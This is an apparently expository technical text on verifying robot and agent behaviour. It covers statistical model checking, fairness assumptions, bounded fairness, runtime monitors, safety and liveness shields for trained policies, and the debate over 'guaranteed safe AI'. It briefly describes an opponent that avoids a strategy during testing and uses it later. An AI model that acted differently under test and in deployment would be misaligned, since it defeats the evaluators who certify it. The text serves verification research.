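Statistical model checking estimates probabilities from simulated runs. It can handle free choices if the tester makes them. Ashok and colleagues study a game between two players and chance, in which the tester can ask which actions are available in the current state and try any of them. In a footnote, they require that either the tester picks the opponent's actions or the opponent "plays fairly". Otherwise the opponent could avoid her best strategy during the test and use it afterwards.

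Suppose the tester tries each of the keeper's options 1,000 times, and the counts happen to match the true probabilities exactly. The calculation for the gate then goes like this:

1. The method divides the allowed error among all the estimates. With δ = 0.05, p_min = 0.02 and five pairs of a state and an option, each estimate gets 0.05 × 0.02/5 = 0.0002.
2. For this allowance and 1,000 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.065. "Divert" therefore serves the robot with probability at least 0.435 and loses it with probability at least 0.435. The remaining 0.13 could go either way.
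3. For the lower bound the method counts the remainder as failure, and for the upper bound as success. The value of "divert" lies between 0.435 and 0.565. The value of "open" is at least 0.835.
4. "Hold" led back to "wait" every time. If it had another outcome, that outcome would have probability at least 0.02, and 422 trials would be enough to find it within the allowed error. So "hold" counts as a loop.

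The worst-case probability over all keepers is 0 because of the loop. If the keeper is strongly fair to "open", the verifier can discard the loop using the method for fair end components, and the guarantee is 0.435. Ten times as many trials would raise it to 0.479. The verifier can now report with 95% confidence that the robot gets through with probability at least 0.43 against every keeper who is strongly fair to "open", provided that no possible outcome has a probability below 0.02.

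The proviso matters most for "hold". Without p_min, observing 1,000 holds without a loss is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a probability of 0.003 per step of moving from "wait" to "lost". With that probability, a fair keeper who holds 1,000 times before opening would lose the robot with probability 0.95, and he could bring the probability of loss as close to 1 as he liked by holding longer. The guaranteed probability would therefore be 0, as it was for the robot whose battery could fail while it waited.

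Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark problems. Given only p_min, it produced an interval for the probability narrower than 0.1 on six of them. On five, including a model of three dining philosophers, the interval was still 0 to 1, which is uninformative. When the algorithm was also given the number of outcomes for each option, every interval was narrower than 0.1, and the one for the philosophers had almost zero width. An engineer certifying a gate may therefore save more testing by listing the possible outcomes of each option than by using a faster simulator. An older method with the same kind of guarantee would have needed between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸²⁵¹⁷ steps on these problems before it changed its first estimate.

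If the model has too many states to try every option in each, the tester can sample whole schedulers. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) describes a scheduler by the seed of a pseudo-random number generator, so the computer needn't store a table of choices. It also derives the confidence bounds needed for testing many schedulers at once. To keep an overall confidence of 95% over 1,000 schedulers, the tester can allow each an error probability of 0.00005. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 3.3 times as many runs per scheduler as testing one alone.

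Finding the bad scheduler is harder. According to *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the difficulty depends on the share of schedulers that are close to the best or worst one. If harming the robot takes 20 particular choices in a row, each from three options, about one random scheduler in 3.5 billion makes them all. Sampling can therefore show that a guarantee is false, but the lowest probability found is only an upper limit on the worst case, as it was for the Go program's opponents.

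### When the keeper makes his own choices

When someone else runs the gate, a tester usually can't make the keeper's choices. If the keeper never diverts during the test, the tester has no data about that option. The method above then has to use 0 as the option's lower bound, which makes the guarantee for the whole gate 0, however many times the keeper opened. To do better, the tester needs another source of information about the detour, such as a trial on a similar one.

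Assuming that the keeper is fair during the test only partly solves the problem. The service guarantee requires him to be fair only to "open", but the test requires him to be fair to every option, because otherwise he can avoid "divert" during the test and use it later. Fairness also sets no deadline. The keeper may hold a million times before he first diverts, so the tester can't say in advance how long the test will take, even with a known p_min.

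Even a tester who can play the keeper is not protected against anything the model's state leaves out, such as the wet floor in the earlier example.

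## Testing, bounding and enforcing the fairness assumption

The guarantee of 0.5 at the gate depends on the keeper being fair, and no test, however long, can establish that he is. A buyer who wants to check the assumption, or to know how long the robot might take to get through, must replace it with a stronger one. Sometimes the buyer can also change the robot or the gate so that the guarantee no longer depends on fairness.

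### What a finite record can show

Fairness is a liveness requirement, so no finite record can refute it. A good record can't confirm it either, because the keeper may stop opening once the test ends. Chatterjee and Henzinger (2006) trace the difficulty to the lack of any bound on when the required event must happen.

Runtime verification studies programs, called monitors, that watch a system while it runs. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) uses the field's standard terms for finite records. A record is a good prefix if every continuation satisfies the requirement, a bad prefix if every continuation violates it, and an ugly prefix if no finite continuation can settle the question. If robots keep returning to the gate with new requests, every record is ugly for strong fairness of "open". If the robot makes only one trip, a record that ends in "served" or "lost" is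 good, because "open" is no longer available. But such a record covers only that trip, and a monitor could never report a violation because no bad records exist.

Fairness also gives no deadline, as the first section showed, because a fair keeper may first hold for any number of steps. For any one fair keeper and any probability below 0.5, there is a number of steps within which he serves the robot with at least that probability. But this number has no upper limit across all fair keepers, so it gives no deadline to a buyer who doesn't know which keeper is on duty.

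In a GR(1) specification, the system must keep reaching its goals if the environment keeps visiting certain states. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) proposes a monitor that, after each step, reports a numerical estimate of whether the environment is doing so, instead of a verdict. Under mild assumptions about how often these states appear, the estimate converges to 1 if the visits continue forever and to 0 otherwise. A robot could use a falling estimate as a reason to try another route. However, the estimate can't support a certificate, because any value after finitely many steps is compatible with either limit.

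### A limit on holds in a row

Bounded fairness limits how many times in a row the keeper may ignore an option. A visit is a step at which the robot is in "wait" and the keeper chooses. If he may hold at most 20 times in a row, the worst he can do is hold 20 times and then divert, so the robot gets through within 21 visits with probability at least 0.5. For a deadline of 20 visits, the guaranteed probability is still 0.

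Alur and Henzinger define a weak and a strong version. Under weak k-boundedness, an option can't be available for more than k consecutive steps without being taken. Under strong k-boundedness, whenever an option has been available k times, consecutively or not, the scheduler has taken it at least once. The robot that paces between A and B needs the strong version, since "open" is never available on two consecutive steps. With a strong bound of 21, the keeper can hold at A only 20 times before he must choose "open". The 21st visit to A comes at step 41, so the deadline is almost twice as many steps away as it is for a robot that stays at A.

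The verifier has to state a specific value for the bound k. Alur and Henzinger's finitary fairness requires only that *some* bound exists. It is no easier to test than ordinary fairness, because any finite record is consistent with a large enough k, and it gives no deadline. For a model with finitely many states, Alur and Henzinger prove that a temporal-logic requirement holds under finitary fairness exactly when it holds under ordinary fairness.

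Fairness and bounded fairness can differ for infinite models. In one of Alur and Henzinger's examples, one process flips a switch and another counts upwards. A fair scheduler can ensure that the switch is on only when the count is a power of two, by making the switch wait increasingly long between turns. If that wait has any fixed bound, the scheduler must eventually flip the switch between two successive powers of two.

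We can calculate k from clock times. Suppose the robot asks every three seconds, and a timer opens the gate once a robot has stood there for 60 seconds. The keeper can then hold at most 20 times, at seconds 0, 3, 6 and so on up to 57. Alur and Henzinger prove the general result that a system meets a requirement for all fixed limits on the speeds of its parts exactly when it meets that requirement under finitary weak fairness. This equivalence fails if one part can become slower and slower relative to another.

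The keeper's memory can also limit how many times it holds in a row. Suppose the keeper is a controller with m internal states, uses no random numbers, and is fair whatever signals it receives. If it could hold more than m times in a row, it would be in the same internal state twice during those holds, and repeating the signals it received in between could make it hold forever. It would then be unfair, so it can hold at most m times in a row. Alur and Henzinger use this kind of argument to conclude that every fair finite-state scheduler is bounded. But the bound may be too large to be useful in practice. With 8 bits of memory it is 256 holds, and with 32 bits it is more than 4 billion, or 136 years at one hold per second.

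A single run of 21 holds in the records refutes the stated bound, but records without one support it only statistically. If 1,000 trips pass without such a run, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of trips contain one, provided that the trips are independent and the keeper's habits don't change. Allowing for those trips lowers the guarantee by at most 0.003. An inspector can test the timer directly by pressing "hold" repeatedly and checking whether the gate opens on time.

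### A floor on the chance of acting

Some keepers are willing to open but still break every fixed limit. Alur and Henzinger point out that a scheduler that flips a coin at each step is fair with probability 1 but bounded with probability 0, because every finite run of heads eventually occurs. For such a keeper, the verifier can instead assume a probability floor: at each visit, whatever happened before, the keeper does something other than hold with probability at least 0.05.

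The worst keeper under this assumption holds with probability 0.95 at each visit and otherwise diverts. Opening would help the robot, and acting more often than he must would bring it through sooner. Within N visits the robot therefore gets through with probability at least

0.5 × (1 − 0.95ᴺ)

which is about 0.495 for N = 90. The table compares the guarantees for different deadlines:

| Deadline | Fairness only | At most 20 holds in a row | Floor of 0.05 |
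|---|---|---|---|
| 20 visits | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 21 visits | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 90 visits | 0 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A minimum probability of opening at each visit and a limit on consecutive holds don't imply each other. A keeper who opens with probability exactly 0.05 at each visit meets the minimum, but on about 34% of trips he holds more than 20 times in a row, which breaks a limit of 20. A keeper who always holds exactly 20 times and then opens stays within that limit but violates the minimum at his first visit, where his probability of opening is zero.

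Data can support a floor only if the keeper's chance of acting stays the same. If he did something other than hold at 100 of 1,000 visits, Hoeffding's inequality gives a chance of at least 0.061 per visit with 95% confidence, which is above the floor. But the same record could come from a keeper who acts at 20% of visits by day and at none by night. The floor then fails for every robot that arrives at night. Splitting the record by time of day would reveal this pattern, but the keeper may respond to something that nobody recorded.

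A keeper who changes after the test can invalidate the floor while remaining fair. Suppose he starts to hold 99.9% of the time. He still acts eventually with probability 1, so the guarantee without a deadline stays at 0.5. But the robot's probability of getting through within 90 visits may now be as low as 0.043.

A machine can supply a probability floor more reliably than a person can. Suppose the gate's controller draws its own random number at each visit and overrides the keeper's hold with probability 1/20. The floor then applies whatever the keeper wants, provided that he can't predict or disable the draw.

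### Watching the gate in service

A fixed limit on holds is a safety requirement, since any violation shows up in a finite record. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, proves that all safety requirements are monitorable. For the gate, the monitor is a counter:

1. When a robot arrives, set the counter to 0.
2. Add 1 each time the keeper holds, and go back to 0 each time he opens.
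3. If the counter reaches 21, withdraw the guarantee of service and alert the operator.

The monitor should read the keeper's button, not the robot's position, because the robot can also return to "wait" after an opening, with probability 0.08. If the monitor counted that return as a hold, it might flag a violation when the keeper had held 20 times and then opened as promised.

When the counter reaches 21, the robot has already missed its deadline, so the alarm mainly protects later robots. A warning at 15 would give the operator time to act. The certificate's safety clause still holds after the alarm because it doesn't depend on the fairness assumption.

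Monitoring a probability floor is less clear-cut, because a keeper who satisfies the floor may hold for any length of time. If the monitor raises an alarm after 90 holds in a row, such a keeper triggers it on at most about 1% of trips, or about ten in 1,000. To reduce the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 trips to about 1%, the monitor has to wait for 225 holds, so a keeper who has stopped acting goes unnoticed for two and a half times as long.

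### Timers and other routes

A working timer on the gate removes the keeper's option to hold for a 21st time from the model, so the guarantee depends on the timer instead of on the keeper's willingness to stop holding. The verifier can also include timer failures. If the timer fails on one trip in 1,000, the worst keeper holds for ever on that trip and diverts on the others, so the guaranteed probability is 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.4995.

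If the owner also removes the detour, the deadline becomes much more useful. With at most 20 holds in a row, the robot gets through within 21 visits with probability at least 0.9. Within 42 visits, it gets a second opening if it needs one, which raises the guaranteed probability to 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.972.

Sometimes nobody can alter the gate, and then the robot needs another route. Earlier, the robot had to choose between waiting at the gate and taking the stairs, which lead to service with probability 0.4. A timeout lets it do both. It waits at the gate and takes the stairs after 21 holds in a row:

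| Robot | Any keeper | Fair keeper | At most 20 holds in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits at the gate for ever | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Takes the stairs at once | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes the stairs after 21 holds | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With a timeout, the patient robot is still guaranteed to get through with probability 0.5 if the keeper respects the limit, and with probability 0.4 if that assumption is false. The timeout hurts only when the keeper is fair but slow, because the robot may leave just before he opens. Unlike fairness, the timeout also guarantees that the robot gets through within 22 steps with probability at least 0.4, whatever the keeper does.

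Distributed computing offers a precedent. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that separate computers cannot be guaranteed to agree on a common value under ordinary fairness if one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger observe that real systems use timeouts to reach agreement anyway. They take this as a sign that ordinary fairness is too weak an assumption for modelling such systems, and show that under finitary fairness the computers can agree no matter how many of them fail.

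### Forcing the agent to be fair

A shield is a program that sits between an agent and its environment and changes the agent's choices when they would break a requirement. Most shields enforce safety. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) presents one that also enforces liveness and works on an already trained policy.

Before the agent starts, the method analyses which moves are possible in the model and sorts the agent's actions with a "strategy template". The agent must never take unsafe actions, and it may take "co-live" actions only finitely often. The template also identifies "live groups" of actions. If the agent keeps returning to the states where a group's actions are available, it must keep taking actions from that group. This is strong fairness again, but applied to the agent's own choices.

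While the agent runs, the shield counts how often the agent has passed up each live group since it last took one of the group's actions. At each step it adjusts the probabilities that the policy proposes:

1. It sets the probability of unsafe actions to 0.
2. It lowers the weight of each co-live action by γ times the number of times the agent has taken it.
3. It raises the weight of each live action by γ times the number of missed chances.
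4. It rescales the weights to add up to 1, deletes any that are no larger than a threshold θ, and rescales again.

Suppose a robot goes to the gate with probability 0.1 and wanders with probability 0.9. Each missed chance adds γ = 0.1 to the weight of going to the gate, and the shield deletes an action once its probability falls to θ = 0.05. After ten missed chances, the weight of going to the gate has risen from 0.1 to 1.1, and its probability is 1.1/2 = 0.55. After 170, the probability of wandering has fallen to 0.9/18 = 0.05, so the shield deletes it and the robot has to go to the gate. The threshold thus makes the fairness condition a bounded one, because the robot can miss at most 170 chances in a row.

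Anand and colleagues prove that a shielded policy satisfies its ω-regular requirement from every state where a suitable template exists. The analysis requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. If the requirement is to visit some states infinitely often and every state can be reached from every other, a small enough γ also keeps the agent's average reward as close as the user likes to what it earned without the shield.

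The experiments used 383 random grids with sides of 5 to 13 cells, where a robot had learned to collect reward and the shield made it keep visiting a target region. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. A simpler method, which adds randomness to the policy, also reaches the region infinitely often, but mostly by accident. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the region much more often. Visits reduced the reward more when the region was far from the places where the robot earned it. Another test used a simulated lunar lander that had learned to touch down safely but not necessarily on the landing pad, and the shield steered it to the pad.

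This kind of shield could stop the robot that learned to park in a corner from staying there, as long as the corner has a way out. But a live group contains only the agent's own actions, so the shield can return the robot to the gate repeatedly but cannot control the keeper. If the keeper always holds, the robot will remain at the gate. If the analysis treats the keeper as an opponent, no template can guarantee service from "wait".

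Anand and colleagues' method can also adapt if an action stops working. If someone notices that the gate's motor has rusted solid, the method can mark the robot's trip to the gate as unavailable and look for another way to meet the requirement, such as taking the stairs.

### Limiting the agent's risk

When some risk is acceptable, a classical safety shield can be too strict, because it blocks every action that could lead to a bad state with any avoidable probability and may leave the agent with hardly anything to do. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) look for a shield that keeps the probability of a bad state below a chosen limit and never interferes with an agent that already respects the limit. They prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, some model has no such shield.

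Their proof uses a model like this one, where the robot's probability of being destroyed must be at most 0.5. A fair coin toss sends the robot left or right, and each side has a safe door and a fatal door. A robot that uses the fatal door on only one side is within the limit, but one that uses it on both sides is always destroyed. When a robot on the left is about to use the fatal door, the shield has no information about what it would have done on the right. If the shield intervenes, it may be interfering with an acceptable robot, and if it never intervenes on either side, it fails to stop the robot that is always destroyed.

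Heck and colleagues therefore look at weaker combinations. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have made the safest choices wherever the run did not go, so it interferes little but may break the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices there, so it keeps the limit but blocks nearly as much as a classical shield. A saturated shield keeps the limit and can't allow any further policy without breaking it. In the example with the doors, a saturated shield might permit the fatal door only on the left.

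To approach a saturated shield, their program starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of choices the agent proposed, each with the history that led to it. After adding a choice, it recomputes the worst case over everything the shield now allows, and keeps the addition only if the result is within the limit. The order of the log matters, since an early risky choice can leave too little of the risk allowance for a later, more useful one. The program can also build the shield while the agent is in use, but it has to wait until an episode ends to update it, because updates during an episode can let an unsafe policy through even if every version of the shield is safe.

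The table shows results for agents trained to ignore safety. Each entry gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The additive δ-shield is an earlier type of shield that uses a local rule to block choices.

| Model | Limit | No shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
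| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77.1% | 0.479; about 100% | 0.050; 84.8% |
| Drone, smaller model | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 20.7% | 0.240; about 100% | 0.200; 65.6% |
| Drone, larger model | 0.05 | 0.912 | 0; 16.0% | 0; 16.0% | 0.050; 25.6% |

In these cases, the δ-shield either did nothing or behaved like the classical one, while the new shield used its whole allowance. The larger drone model has about 87,000 states, and the shields still answered at least 700 queries per second in the speed tests. These results assume that the model is fully known and that the agent makes all the choices in it.

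A safety shield can also lower the guaranteed probability of service. Suppose the robot is allowed to get lost with probability at most 0.1, and the keeper can divert. Going to the gate then carries a risk of 0.5, so a shield that enforces the limit has to keep the robot away from the gate at least four times out of five. The guaranteed probability of service falls to 0.1. This is the same problem as the parked robot, except that here the designer's own risk limit causes it, perhaps without the designer noticing. The designer should compute both guarantees for the shielded robot, because the shield has changed the robot's policy.

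### When another component owes the fairness

The keeper may be a program or another learned agent. The verifier can then use assume-guarantee reasoning, which splits the work into two proofs. One shows that the robot gets through if the gate is fair, and the other shows that the gate is fair. If the second proof establishes fairness on only 95% of trips, the robot's guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.

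Shields can also help with the environment if the buyer controls the gate's software. A shield like that of Anand and colleagues can treat "open" as a live action of the gate and, with a threshold, limit the number of consecutive holds. The robot's certificate can then refer to the gate's shield instead of relying on an assumption about a gate the buyer doesn't control.

The reasoning is circular when each agent's certificate assumes what the other's guarantees. Suppose the gate's certificate guarantees that it opens infinitely often if the robot asks infinitely often, and the robot's certificate guarantees that it asks infinitely often if the gate opens infinitely often. If the robot never asks and the gate never opens, both guarantees hold because both premises are false. Each supplier can have a correct proof, and the buyer still gets no service. Two learned agents could easily end up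 in this state, for example if each learned in training to wait for the other to move.

Guarantees with fixed limits avoid the problem. Suppose the gate is guaranteed to hold at most 20 times in a row as long as the robot has met its guarantee so far, and the robot is guaranteed to ask within five steps as long as the gate has met its own. If either guarantee were ever broken, there would be a first step at which that happened. But both guarantees had been met until then, so both still applied at that step, and neither could have been broken. The argument doesn't work for a guarantee that something happens "infinitely often", because there is no first step at which such a guarantee fails.

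Without fixed limits, at least one component has to make its promise unconditionally. The verifier can check this by drawing an arrow from each promise to the promises it relies on. A loop containing only "infinitely often" promises needs a further argument, such as a measure of progress that one component advances without waiting for the other.

### Can anyone model an open environment?

Timers, shields and agreements between components all belong in a model, and a certificate is only as reliable as that model. Making the model accurate enough may be manageable for a gate in a known building, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can do it for an agent that acts in the world at large.

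Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues make the most ambitious proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It calls for a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the gate, the free choices and the fairness assumption would be part of the world model. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, has supported work in this direction through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

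In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs can apply only to rough approximations of the physical world. He also doubts that anyone could collect sufficiently complete and up-to-date data about the world's state. Delgrange similarly criticizes existing methods for verifying agents while they learn. He says some need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, some need the full dynamics of the environment, and others don't scale to large problems. He argues that in open-ended settings, these requirements aren't met just where guarantees are most needed.

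One reply is that a model doesn't have to predict everything. It can leave a choice free or give only an interval for a probability, as the gate example does for the keeper, and a proof then covers every possibility that remains. This seems right, but allowing more possibilities can weaken the guarantee. If the model leaves the keeper entirely free, the guaranteed probability is 0, and any assumption that raises it is a claim about the world that somebody has to defend. A free choice also covers only the options the model includes. If a forklift can block the gate and the model contains no forklift, leaving the keeper free doesn't make the proof cover that case.

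Delgrange proposes to keep correcting the model during deployment. His example is a warehouse delivery robot, trained mainly in one corridor, that discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. A verifier that tracked the model's reliability at each location would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot would have to collect more data before relying on it. A related idea is to keep every model that is consistent with the data and accept a new policy only if it improves performance under all of them.

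For an environment that no existing model covers, Delgrange suggests that a language model could write a new one as a program for a tool such as PRISM. A model checker would then test the program against the specification, and the agent's experience would lead to revisions. The model checker can find contradictions in the program, but only observation can show whether it matches the building, with the same limits as observing a keeper. For example, last week's calibration won't show whether forklifts will start using the main corridor next week.

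Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and acknowledges that much is missing. The methods that accept only certified improvements need a great deal of data and work mainly on small problems. Their extension to deep learning has theorems but no practical algorithm that plans with the learned model. The shields from 2025 and 2026 are more developed but don't address open environments. Anand and colleagues assume the possible transitions are known, and Heck and colleagues assume their probabilities are known too. Heck and colleagues suggest their approach could extend to cases where only the safety-relevant part of the model is known.

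The critics' argument applies less strongly to fairness when somebody can build the assumption into the environment. If a timer overrides a keeper after a minute, nobody has to predict his behavior. The argument still applies in full to strangers, traffic and other companies' software, because the robot's buyer can neither install a timer there nor inspect one.
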